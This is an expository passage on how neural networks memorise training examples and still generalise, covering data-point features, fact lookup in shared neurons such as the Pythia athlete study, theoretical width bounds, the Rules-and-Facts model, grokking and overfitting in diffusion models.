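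A rough calculation shows why memorising can remain the better strategy for so long. Reproducing five features perfectly lowers the average loss by 0.0005, or a total of 250 over 500,000 examples. A network could achieve the same reduction by reproducing 250 of the examples exactly and outputting zero for the rest.

The update changes how to interpret the earlier results. The original networks learned generalising features from 5,000 or 10,000 examples onwards because training did not find a memorising solution that would have fitted the training data better. Jermyn's figure of ten occurrences therefore describes the solution that training reaches under particular settings rather than the solution with the lowest loss. The update discusses only training loss, so it doesn't show whether the peak in test loss would remain with better training.

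### Looking for stored examples in other networks

Olah tried to find memorised examples in a network with 512 hidden units trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Researchers don't know the true features of such a network, but they do know its training examples. Real features overlap, and a memorised example may activate some of them too, so he searched for the direction v in which each example stands out most:

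D*ᵢ = maximum over v of (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v·hⱼ)².

Most examples had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times as high as a typical one. These tended to be oddly written digits. Olah was tempted to regard them as memorised special cases but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn reproduced the curve, but its shape hardly changed during training, and an untrained network with random weights ranked the examples in much the same order. Weight decay had little effect on the scores, and the scores were not distinctive for the training images that the network got wrong. D* is what statisticians call leverage, a measure of how unusual one data point is among the others. An odd image produces unusual activations even in a random network, so a high score does not show that the network stored the image during training.

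Using a second network to look for data-point features can produce features that the original model doesn't have. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input. When one input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that responded to that input and produced the right output for it, although the layer treated the input like any other. Such features appeared when an input was repeated and the training also rewarded sparse activity. An extra penalty, which made the transcoder respond to small changes in the input as the layer does, largely removed the feature. Without such a check, a data-point feature in a transcoder may reflect the transcoder's training data rather than what the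 model under study has memorised.

Outside the original toy model, the clearest examples of stored training data come from a network that is wide relative to its training set. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a network with one hidden ReLU layer that learns to remove noise from images, a simplified version of the diffusion models that generate pictures. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are sufficiently different, one locally optimal solution gives each image its own hidden unit. The unit's weights are a scaled copy of the image, and any remaining units are unused. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces appeared in its weights. After training on 10,000 faces, the weights reflected statistics of the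 whole collection.

The one-concept-per-neuron view is correct about this solution, which is a lookup table. Data-point features therefore require superposition only when there are more examples than units to store them. The proof shows that such a solution exists, not that training must find it, though Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that common training methods favour it. In full-sized image generators, including Stable Diffusion, they found that memorised images produced strong activity in a few units, while new images produced more even activity. They expect a single model to generalise on common kinds of image and memorise rare ones, because real collections contain both.

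Diffusion models also show something like the disordered stretch. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes models of several widths trained on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images. The models copied training images when the training set was small and generated new images when it was large. Around the boundary, they temporarily produced more spurious patterns, which in associative memory research are stable outputs that match no stored example. Models with fewer parameters crossed the boundary at smaller training sets, as expected if capacity is the limit. In Jermyn's toy networks, the number of times each feature occurred seemed to matter more than capacity.

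None of these experiments explains how a network stores arbitrary answers that have to share units. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) comes closer, with a small network that learned an entire table of random bits. The solution was spread fairly evenly over all its neurons. Over a reasonable range of sizes, the network stored about 2 bits per parameter, while the author's best hand-built scheme stored only 1.58.

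## How can shared neurons look up separate facts?

A network that represents a name must still look up facts about it, for example to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Neither half of the name is enough, since there are other Michaels and other Jordans. Adding up separate evidence from each half doesn't work either. Suppose a network gives every first and last name a number, and answers "basketball" whenever the two numbers add up to more than some threshold. If the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both exceed the threshold, then at least one of the invented names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan must exceed it too, because the two invented names have the same combined total as the two real ones. The network needs a nonlinear step to respond to the combination of first and last name.

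The simplest such step is a dedicated neuron for each person. Let "michael" be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let "jordan" do the same for the last name. The neuron

a = ReLU(michael + jordan − 1)

outputs 1 if both names are present and 0 otherwise, so it computes a logical AND. Eight people need eight such neurons. The alternative is computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more new features than it has neurons, and each neuron does part of the work for many features.

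### Eight names in six neurons

A network with six neurons can recognise eight famous athletes. Each athlete has a three-digit binary code, such as 000 for Michael Jordan, 001 for Tim Duncan, 010 for Babe Ruth and 111 for Lionel Messi. Each digit has two neurons, one for the four people whose code has a 0 in that place and one for the four with a 1. A neuron has a weight of 1 for the first and last names of its own four people, a weight of 0 for all other names, and a bias of −1. It therefore outputs 1 if the first name and the last name both come from its group, even if they belong to different people. The network adds up the six outputs, subtracts 2.5 and classifies the name as famous if the result is positive.

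Michael and Jordan both have the code 000, so one neuron is active for each digit and the score is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Michael Duncan combines 000 with 001. The codes agree on the first two digits, but for the third digit each neuron receives input from only one name, so its output is 1 − 1 = 0. The score is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the network rejects the name. Michael Messi combines 000 with 111, activates no neurons and scores −2.5. The network rejects every mixed pair because different codes differ in at least one digit, so the score is at most −0.5.

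Giving each of N people a distinct binary code takes log₂ N digits, rounded up, with two neurons per digit. Four people need four neurons, which saves nothing over one neuron per person, but 64 people need only 12, and about a million (2²⁰) need 40.

The number of weights does not shrink in the same way. With a million people, each of the 40 neurons has a weight for every first name and every last name, about 84 million weights in all. Half of them are zero, which leaves 40 non-zero weights per person. A dedicated AND neuron needs only two. Sharing therefore cuts the number of neurons by a factor of about 26,000 but multiplies the number of non-zero weights by 20. (An ordinary layer also stores its zeros, and then the dedicated version would need 2.2 trillion weights.)

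The weights have to record which last name goes with which first name. There are N! ways to pair N first names with N last names, so recording one pairing takes at least log₂ N! bits, however the neurons are arranged. For a million people, that is about 18.5 million bits.

Even two neurons can distinguish true pairs of names from mixed ones. Each first name is assigned a different number, the matching last name is assigned the negative of that number, and s is the sum for the pair in the input. The two neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). For a true pair both are 0, and for a mixed pair exactly one is active. This works for any number of people, but the weights now have to distinguish a million values, which takes about 20 bits each. The output is also less useful, because both neurons are 0 for every famous person, so a later layer can't use them to identify the person. The six neurons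 produce a different pattern for each athlete, from which a later layer could compute the sport.

Both networks rely on no two athletes sharing a name. Suppose two athletes named Michael have codes 000 and 110. The name then has a weight of 1 in both neurons for the first digit and both for the second, so the six-neuron network wrongly accepts Michael with the last names coded 010 and 100. Longer codes reduce such errors, but many real people share names, and a language model has to handle that overlap.

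### Athletes in a language model

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published a study of how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team narrowed the lookup down to feed-forward layers 2 to 6. These layers took the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the last name as input, and a linear readout of their output gave baseball, basketball or American football. This reduced model was right for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

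The five layers have 51,200 neurons, and the full dataset had about 1,500 athletes. We therefore can't rule out a separate neuron for each athlete from these numbers alone, so the team had to test the mechanism itself.

One hypothesis, single-step detokenisation, was a looser version of the six-neuron network. Each neuron reads the names directly, responds to several athletes and adds all the model's stored facts about them to the output. Every neuron that responds to a given athlete adds that athlete's true facts, while the facts about other people largely average out.

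If every neuron reads the names directly, the layers should not depend on one another. To test this, the team cut the connections between pairs of layers by replacing what one layer passed to another with its average value. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. They regarded this as weak evidence against direct reading, because layer 2 might change all names in the same fixed way and later layers might rely on that change.

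The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. To test this, the team took nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and replaced each neuron's value with its average, one neuron at a time. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the professional league and the year of an Olympic Games. The result also counts against a dedicated Michael Jordan neuron, which should have mattered for all nine facts. But the test covered only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one neuron's value is replaced.

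The most elaborate test asked where the model computes the AND. For any neuron, let E be its average activation for a given kind of name. The team calculated

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other last name) + E(neither).

If a neuron only adds up evidence from the two names, the result is 0. For a perfect AND, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The team then measured how much of this excess arose in the activation functions of neurons that fed the sport readout directly. The median share was about 23%, which means many of these neurons were passing on ANDs that earlier layers had already computed.

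The other hypothesis, hash and lookup, was that the early layers scramble each full name into its own pattern, nearly at right angles to the patterns for all other names, including those that share a first or last name. Later layers look up that pattern. A neuron could then respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without responding to either Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, which is impossible if it only adds a contribution from the first name to one from the last name.

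Under the strict form of the hypothesis, the scrambling layers store nothing about particular people, so a linear probe should not be able to read the sport from them. But the probe was right about 50% of the time even on the summed names, where chance is 33%. Its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with the clearest increase between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones.

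The layers did scramble names, however. A linear layer would give Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan the same average output as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team compared the actual distance between these two averages with the distance expected for unrelated names. Most layers went 60% to 70% of the way to destroying the linear relationship. With randomly shuffled weights, the layers went only 20% to 40% of the way, which suggests that training had made them better at telling names apart.

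One neuron in layer 5 responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its value with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links" and to part of the word "goalkeeping", so it probably does not stand for baseball alone.

Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that single-step detokenisation was clearly false and that hash and lookup was false in its strict form. A weaker version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers scramble names and also pick up some information about the sport, fitted the results, but they found it extremely hard to test. The study is good evidence against two simple accounts of shared neurons, but the researchers thought they had mostly failed to work out how the layers perform the lookup.

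### Building layers that store chosen facts

It is easier to study a lookup when researchers choose all the facts themselves. In the experiment in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, a small network received two inputs, which one can think of as a person and a question, and had to give the random yes-or-no answer in the corresponding cell of a table. Each neuron computes

ReLU(row weight + column weight + bias),

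and the network adds up the neurons' contributions. Take a table with the rows 111, 010 and 101. One neuron can respond to rows 1 and 3 in combination with columns 1 and 3, and so contributes 101, 000 and 101. A second neuron can respond to rows 1 and 2 in combination with column 2, and contributes 010, 010 and 000. Together they give the whole table, whereas dedicated AND neurons would need one neuron for each of the six 1s.

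The trained networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a table with 100 rows and 100 columns takes 5,000 parameters, or about 25 neurons with 200 input weights each. Using one neuron for every row would take 100 neurons, and using one for every 1 in the table would take about 5,000. Unlike the simple example, the trained networks used fractional weights and subtracted some neurons from others. The author could not fully explain how they stored more than the best hand-built scheme.

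Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built larger lookups directly in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*. (An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a feed-forward layer.) Each fact pairs a key vector, such as one for "France", with a value vector, such as one for "Paris". A layer stores a fact if its output for the key overlaps more with the right value than with any other value. If each key has its own neuron, storing F facts takes F neurons and on the order of dF parameters, where d is the number of entries in each vector.

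Their design needs fewer because it first computes a short code for the value and then expands the code with a fixed random matrix. A code of about log F numbers, times a constant, is enough to tell F values apart if the values are not too similar. The neurons that compute the code are gated. Each one calculates two weighted sums of the input, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the other. Dugan and colleagues choose the weights of one sum at random and solve for the weights of the other. For each number in the code, every fact gives one linear equation and every neuron provides d unknown weights, so F/d neurons are enough for almost any set of keys. All of these neurons take part in every equation, so none of them belongs to a single fact.

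Suppose there are a million facts, the vectors have length 1,000 and the code has 50 numbers. Each number then takes 1,000 neurons, so the layer needs 50,000 neurons and about 150 million parameters. With a neuron for every fact, it would need a million neurons and at least a billion parameters.

When the values are well spaced, the number of parameters grows as F log F, where F is the number of facts. It cannot grow more slowly in any design whose parameters each hold a fixed number of bits, because choosing one of F values for each of F keys takes F log₂ F bits. In experiments, the constructed layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues, but about 20 times as many as layers trained in the ordinary way. When Dugan and colleagues kept the two-part design but trained both parts, it needed about 4 times as many as ordinarily trained layers.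 The design explains how the number of parameters grows with the number of facts, but not why trained layers need so few.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, who include much of the same team, used a simpler method that makes the interference explicit. Random weights turn each key k into a pattern φ(k) over the layer's m neurons. The output weights are the sum

B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + … + v_F φ(k_F)ᵀ,

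where vᵢ is the value for key kᵢ, and each term is a grid containing the product of every entry of vᵢ with every entry of φ(kᵢ). Each fact therefore changes practically every output weight. When key k₁ arrives, the output is v₁ multiplied by the overlap of φ(k₁) with itself, plus small amounts of all the other values, because their keys' patterns overlap slightly with φ(k₁).

The margin is the gap between the score of the right value and that of its closest competitor. For evenly spread keys and values, Garcia and colleagues prove that with high probability it is at least

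1 − C √(F log F / (md)),

where C is a constant. The interference term depends on the product md, which is proportional to the number of parameters, rather than on the number of neurons alone. A layer can therefore store the same number of facts with half as many neurons if the vectors are twice as long. An improved version of the method needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues, but still 6 to 10 times more than trained layers.

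They also prove that any layer of this type can be rewritten as a sum over its stored examples, after correcting for correlations between its neurons. The proof uses the layer's own outputs as the values and holds for any weights, so it does not show that training stores facts by adding them up one at a time.

A layer also has to work inside a transformer, where attention supplies an imprecise version of the key. Garcia and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer could not use a stored fact reliably until the margin was well above zero. The earlier experiments had also required changes to the transformer, according to *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a plain-language account by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues. The researchers removed the connections that let information bypass the feed-forward layer and froze parts of the attention layer, so that the transformer would read the stored facts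 instead of memorising them elsewhere. These results show what shared neurons can do in a favourable setting, but nobody has shown that large language models use the same designs.

### Computing takes more width than storing

The name network can handle a million people with 40 neurons only because its input has a separate value for each of two million names. Inside a language model, a layer gets its input from another layer of limited width, so the names arrive in superposition. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, calculated how wide a network must be when both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition.

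One of their tasks is to compute F ANDs, each combining two of the inputs. The same network has to be able to compute any list of F such pairs when someone changes its parameters and nothing else. Two different lists need different parameters, so there must be at least as many parameter settings as lists. The logarithm of the number of lists is of order F log F, and the parameters must therefore contain at least that many bits, up to a constant factor. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with m × m weights of limited precision, it follows that

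m = Ω(√(F log F)).

A layer can represent F results with a width of only O(log F) if few of them are active at once. Doubling the width roughly squares the number of results the layer can represent, but at most about quadruples the number it can compute. This limit on computation holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is below one half.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the bound, with a width of O(√F log F) when at most two inputs are active. Where each input belongs to only a few ANDs, it uses the same method as the name network, in which both inputs of an AND feed the same group of neurons and a bias of −1 keeps those neurons inactive unless both inputs are present. The groups overlap, so further steps average out the interference and round the results to exactly 0 or 1 before the next layer uses them. The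 required network size grows steeply with the number of active inputs, v, by a factor that includes v·2ᵛ, and that term alone exceeds 10,000 for ten active inputs.

The fact-storing layers are consistent with this limit. They need about F log F parameters, so if a layer has as many neurons as the vectors have entries, its width must be about √(F log F).

Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to a network that must be able to perform every task in the family, and that a single task may need far less. For example, Hänni and colleagues constructed a layer that computes the ANDs of all possible pairs among d features. It produces about d²/2 results with a width of only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the allowed error. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit, because a network that computes every pair does not have to store which pairs to compute. By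 contrast, the pairing of first and last names is arbitrary, so the parameters have to record it.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that every pairwise AND can already be read from suitable layers with random weights, using the right linear map. Reading "Michael AND Jordan" from a trained layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that the model uses it.

### Whether training finds such solutions

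Small networks sometimes learn to compute with shared neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute values of its inputs, which takes two neurons per input without sharing. When the inputs were sparse, the network shared neurons. Shi and colleagues describe one of the arrangements it learned, in which one neuron also activates an unrelated output, a second neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later trained networks on lists of ANDs and found signs of the grouping that Adler and Shavit had designed by hand.

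The best-known example is in dispute. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. An obvious solution is to use each neuron for one input and ignore the other 50 inputs. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. They called this compressed computation, but already suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, because the network seemed to depend less on sparse inputs than they expected.

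Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network represented its inputs along random directions that were not exactly at right angles, and a connection around the neurons carried this interference to the output. In effect, the neurons had to fit

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

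where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. The network could lower its loss by fitting the mixture as well as the ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network that had trained with it. A solution they built from M alone reproduced the general pattern of the losses but did not match the trained network. Their curves come from single training runs, as Shi and colleagues note, and the full mechanism remains unexplained.

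In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the bypass connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100. This may be because a fourth-power loss favours spreading the error across inputs. Suppose one solution has an error of 1 on half of the inputs and no error on the others, while a second has an error of 0.8 on every input. The average squared error is lower for the first (0.5 against 0.64), but the average fourth power is lower for the second (0.41 against 0.5).

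In the resulting network, each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activation pattern to the neurons of another input, the strongest output became the one for the second input in every pair they tested. Ignoring half of the inputs would have given 28 times the network's loss. These results are strong evidence that the network computes in superposition, though its outputs were about 19% too small on average.

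These networks apply the same simple function to every input, so they have no arbitrary facts to store. In another toy study, *Compressed Computation* (2025), the networks compute ANDs with few neurons but plenty of parameters, so they don't test the limit on parameters either. Language models also train with a loss based on the probability of the correct token, not with squared or fourth-power error. The networks that learned random tables were trained with that kind of loss on arbitrary answers, and they spread the work over all their neurons.

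## How can one network learn a rule and keep the exceptions?

English speakers can form the past tense of a verb they have never heard by adding "-ed", as in "jumped", but they have to learn "went" separately. A model with only the rule would write "goed", and a model that only stored the forms in its training data would fail on every new verb. Linguists and cognitive scientists have long argued over whether people use two mechanisms, a rule and a word list, or one distributed system. A language model handles both kinds of verb with the same layers, so it needs some way to store the exceptions and still get regular verbs right.

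### Why rare cases are worth memorising

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that when much of the data consists of rare kinds of example, a model may have to memorise single examples to do well on new data. Suppose there are 4,000 rare kinds of photograph, each making up one in 10,000 of all photographs, and 40% together. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, about 1,470 of these kinds will appear exactly once. A model that can't learn from a single example has to guess on new photographs of those kinds, which are nearly 15% of all new photographs.

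A rare kind that appears once looks just like a mislabelled photograph, so the learner can't memorise only the useful examples and does best by fitting both. How much it gains depends on how rare the kinds are. If 400,000 kinds made up the same 40%, nearly 4,000 of them would appear once in training, but those would make up only 0.4% of new photographs.

Feldman's argument is about exceptions that help with similar new cases. Other facts, such as a country's capital, are little help in predicting anything else, and a model needs them only when someone asks for them.

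### The Rules-and-Facts model

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study facts of this second kind. Each training input x is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows the rule

y = sign(w⋆·x/√d),

where w⋆ is a fixed list of weights, called the teacher, which the learner never sees. With probability ε, the label is a coin toss, which stands for a fact. The learner receives n examples without being told which of them are facts.

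The learner's generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with the teacher, and its memorisation error is the share of facts (the random training labels) that it gets wrong. If only generalisation error counted, the facts would be noise. A learner that knew the rule perfectly and nothing else would get half of the facts wrong, because half of the random labels match the teacher's. When ε is 1, there is no rule to learn and the task becomes Gardner's capacity problem.

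The simplest learner is a single neuron with d weights. Training minimises its errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights, whose strength is λ. With a very small λ and few enough examples, the neuron can fit every label. Under the hinge loss, a common training loss, Cover's limit of two examples per weight applies if all the labels are random. If only a tenth are random, the limit is about 3.8, according to the formula that Farné and colleagues derive. But the neuron's weights set a single direction, and fitting the facts turns it away from the teacher's. Increasing λ improves the rule up to a point but causes more errors on the facts. No value of λ makes the errors on both the rule and the facts reasonably low.

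The next learner passes the input through p neurons with fixed random weights and trains only the p output weights. As p grows, it becomes possible for both errors to be low at once. Most of the analysis covers the limit of infinitely many neurons, known as kernel regression, where the learner compares each new input with every training input.

### How the two tasks share the weights

For the squared-error loss, a short calculation shows how one set of weights can do both jobs. An activation function can be split into a straight-line part of strength μ₁ and a nonlinear remainder of strength μ⋆. Two random inputs with many entries are nearly at right angles, so their remainders have almost nothing in common. If cⱼ is the coefficient that training gives to example j, the output for training example i is approximately

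f(xᵢ) = μ₁² Σⱼ cⱼ (xⱼ·xᵢ)/d + μ⋆² cᵢ.

The sum is an ordinary linear rule, to which every example contributes. The last term is a correction that applies only to example i. For a new input this term disappears, leaving only the linear rule. The learner can therefore memorise an answer that contradicts the rule for one example without carrying that answer over to other inputs.

The remainder also affects how well the learner finds the rule. On new inputs, the kernel learner gives the same answers as a single linear neuron trained with a penalty of

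(λ + μ⋆²)/μ₁².

According to Farné and colleagues' formula for the best λ, this quantity should equal π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1, which is about 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are random. If μ⋆²/μ₁² is 0.94, λ can be practically zero, and the learner recalls every fact while learning the rule as well as any learner of this type can. If the ratio is smaller, λ has to make up the difference, and the learner no longer fits all the facts. If the ratio is larger, the learner still recalls every fact but learns the rule less well, because the excess acts as too strong a penalty.

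The ratio is about 0.36 for ReLU and 0.09 for erf, a smooth S-shaped function. In a calculation with ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input value, the ReLU kernel could recall almost all the facts and still generalise well, while the erf kernel could not do both. The best ratio does not depend on the number of examples, but it rises to about 1.5 when a fifth of the labels are random and 5.3 when half are.

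In that calculation, the lowest generalisation error with squared-error loss was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The gap matters more in large datasets, because four times as much data halves the generalisation error with squared-error loss but would cut it to a quarter with the best possible method. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and also keep the facts. With the hinge loss, the learner that is best at the rule always fails to retain some facts.

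The model uses the same neurons for the rule and the facts. Every training example contributes to every output weight, so deleting one of the random neurons would slightly weaken the rule and all the facts. The representation is distributed, but not because neurons are scarce. The kernel limit has infinitely many neurons, and a finite network generally needs at least n neurons to fit n labels exactly under squared error. The model therefore shows that a rule and its exceptions can share weights, but not that they can do so when there are more items than neurons.

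### Cats, dogs and random automobiles

Farné and colleagues then built a similar task from CIFAR-10 photographs. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave each automobile a random label. Kernel learners again faced a trade-off. One kernel was best at telling new cats from dogs, but a different kernel was best at this among those that fit nearly all the labels. The theory did not apply exactly to photographs, since two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ performed differently on them.

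Next they trained image networks with two and four layers, each with about 2.7 million parameters, on 6,144 photographs that included 1,228 automobiles. After training, they refitted only the output weights, using different values of λ. In the two-layer network with random, untrained features, the output weights that did best on new cats and dogs got a substantial share of the automobile labels wrong. Training the features improved both scores but did not remove the trade-off. In the four-layer network, the output weights that did best on new cats and dogs also got every automobile label right.

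That network passes only 432 values to its output, or one for every 2.8 automobiles, which is too few for each automobile to have its own. By Cover's limit, 432 weights can fit about 864 arbitrary labels on unrelated inputs, which is fewer than the number of automobiles alone. The earlier layers must therefore have stored much of the information, by representing the photographs in a way that let one set of output weights separate them. With the 432 values from the untrained network, the output weights could not fit all the random labels, even without a penalty.

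The task is easier than learning irregular verbs in one respect, because all the exceptions are automobiles. The network can recognise them as a group and process them differently from cats and dogs, whereas nothing about the form of "go" marks it as irregular. Farné and colleagues caution that the experiment does not explain how training builds such features or show that depth is the cause. When they applied the penalty during training rather than afterwards, the deeper networks again kept the facts while test error fell, but several of those runs had not converged.

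### Grokking and the cost of memorising

In grokking, a network memorises the training answers first and learns the rule much later. Power and colleagues reported this delay in 2022. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained it as a competition between two circuits (parts of the network's computation), one that stores the training answers and one that calculates them.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this account. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that can produce the answers with smaller weights. Storing more answers takes larger weights, while calculating them takes the same weights for any number of answers. The calculating circuit develops more slowly, so the network memorises first and then shifts to calculating once that circuit can produce the answers with smaller weights. Below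 a critical dataset size, storing the answers takes smaller weights, so weight decay does not drive the shift.

Huang and colleagues tested how this critical dataset size depends on the width of the network. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible problems. A network of width 64 solved nearly all unseen problems after training on 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. They also measured how many random answers each network could memorise, and this number rose with width. So as a network grows, it can memorise more examples but needs fewer to learn the rule.

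These two trends produce four kinds of training run. If the dataset is too large for the network to memorise, the network may store part of it and then start to generalise, which raises its accuracy on both old and new problems. If the network can memorise everything and the dataset is well below the critical size, the network never learns the rule. If the dataset is near the critical size, the network learns a mixture of the two solutions and reaches middling accuracy. The network groks if the dataset is well above the critical size but still small enough to memorise.

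Double descent follows if the dataset is small enough. With 2,600 training examples, accuracy on new problems first rose with width, then fell to zero for widths between 24 and 40, and rose again in wider networks. The networks in the middle range could memorise all the examples, but at their size memorising was still more efficient than learning the rule. With 3,000 examples accuracy only dipped, and with 4,000 or more the dip disappeared. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would make double descent reappear, because it would raise the critical size. When they squared the sum before taking the remainder, the accuracy of networks trained on 3,000 examples dipped much more clearly, reaching zero at width 24.

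The prediction about the harder rule is the best evidence, since Huang and colleagues derived it from the theory before testing it. They found that total weight size fell when networks grokked, as the theory requires, and rose when networks generalised because they could not memorise everything. But they inferred which circuit a network was using from its accuracy on new problems instead of identifying the circuits inside it. Results also varied a good deal between runs of the same small network, and some runs never generalised.

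This explanation is compatible with Song and Ye's, in which a delay appears when the network memorises faster than it finds the rule. The network can first learn the solution that is faster to find, then replace it if the other is more efficient. Neither explanation involves how many items share a neuron.

### When facts get in the way of a rule

Huang and colleagues also mixed 3,000 addition problems with between 3,000 and 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. The networks could learn the addition rule but had to memorise the subtraction answers. They solved new addition problems only when they were about 1,570 times larger than a network that had to learn addition alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks keep memorising because subtraction has no rule to switch to, and that a very large network has enough spare parameters to learn the addition rule anyway.

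Doubling the number of random answers hardly changed the network size at which addition succeeded, so a shortage of storage doesn't explain this well. Sharing neurons between the two tasks may instead have made the addition rule harder to learn. When Huang and colleagues divided the neurons of each feed-forward layer into two groups, one for addition and one for subtraction, the rule appeared in much smaller networks. The evidence is limited, since they ran each setting three times and reported only the best result.

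### Four neurons for each exception

A network can also generalise while keeping its exceptions in dedicated neurons. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, construct such a network as part of a proof. They start with a small network that computes the rule and add four ReLU neurons for every training example whose label departs from it. The four neurons look only at the first number in the input, z, and together compute

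ψ(z) = ReLU(z − a + s) − ReLU(z − a) − ReLU(z − a − s) + ReLU(z − a − 2s).

This function is zero for most inputs. It equals s when z, the input's first number, is between a and a + s, and falls to zero on either side. Suppose the rule gives 2 for an example with z = 0.3, but its label is 5. With a = 0.3 and s = 0.001, the function equals 0.001 at that example, so multiplying it by 3,000 adds the missing 3. Inputs with z below 0.299 or above 0.302 get no correction.

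The corrections hardly affect new data if the intervals are narrow enough. In the proof, they are narrow enough to separate all the training examples with a chosen probability. For 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them exceptions, and a 95% chance of success, a new input has at most about a one in two million chance of falling within any of the intervals. The network needs large weights to do this, because a narrower interval requires a larger multiplier.

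This construction is close to the lookup-table version of the one-concept-per-neuron view, with four neurons per exception instead of one. It works because the network has enough neurons, and it shows that a network can keep exceptions without shared neurons. But Madhow and Wang use it only to show that a fairly small network can fit both the rule and the exceptions. They do not expect trained networks to contain it.

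Their main result concerns a learner that picks a network at random from all those of a given size that fit the training data. If a small network can fit the data, very many large networks behave like it, because most of the weights attached to unused neurons can take any value. A random choice is therefore likely to generalise. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error rate on new inputs is roughly the network's width times ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the small network. For a network 100 neurons wide with 1% wrong labels, the bound is already 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The proof shows that a network can in principle generalise while storing its training labels exactly, but it is weak evidence about the wide networks people use.

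### Harmless and harmful overfitting

Researchers call overfitting benign if a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still does well on new data. "Overfitting" here means only an exact fit, whether harmful or not. This can happen in both the kernel learner and the construction by Madhow and Wang because each wrong label changes the output at its own training example and almost nowhere else. In practice, an exact fit often does moderate harm. Madhow and Wang cite experiments by Mallinar and colleagues in which models that fitted noisy labels exactly usually did somewhat worse on new data, but not disastrously.

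Diffusion models are a counterexample. An exact fit to the training data is harmful for them, even though they learn by ordinary regression, predicting the noise in noisy versions of the training images. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*.

A denoiser is trained on each image many times, with different noise each time. The noisy versions of an image form a cluster around it, and the best way to predict the noise in all the clusters is to map each noisy version back to the training image it came from. A denoiser that does this perfectly turns pure noise into copies of the training images. Large models average out the random details of particular noise samples, as benign overfitting would suggest, but this brings them closer to copying the training images.

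Urfin and colleagues calculated the errors of a simplified network with fixed random features, and also trained image networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces. As the models grew, test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but it settled above its earlier minimum. In the simplified network, the rise began when the number of features was comparable to the number of images, n, and the peak came at around n × m features. In typical training runs m is about 2,000, so real models are usually far below the peak, in the range where larger models do worse.

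In the face experiments, large models trained with early stopping still did better than models of any size trained without regularisation. In the theory, large models with a weight penalty did too. So size alone doesn't determine whether storing examples is harmful. In the Rules-and-Facts model, a stored label has almost no effect on new inputs, whereas in a diffusion model the stored images determine what the model produces.

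### What superposition leaves unexplained

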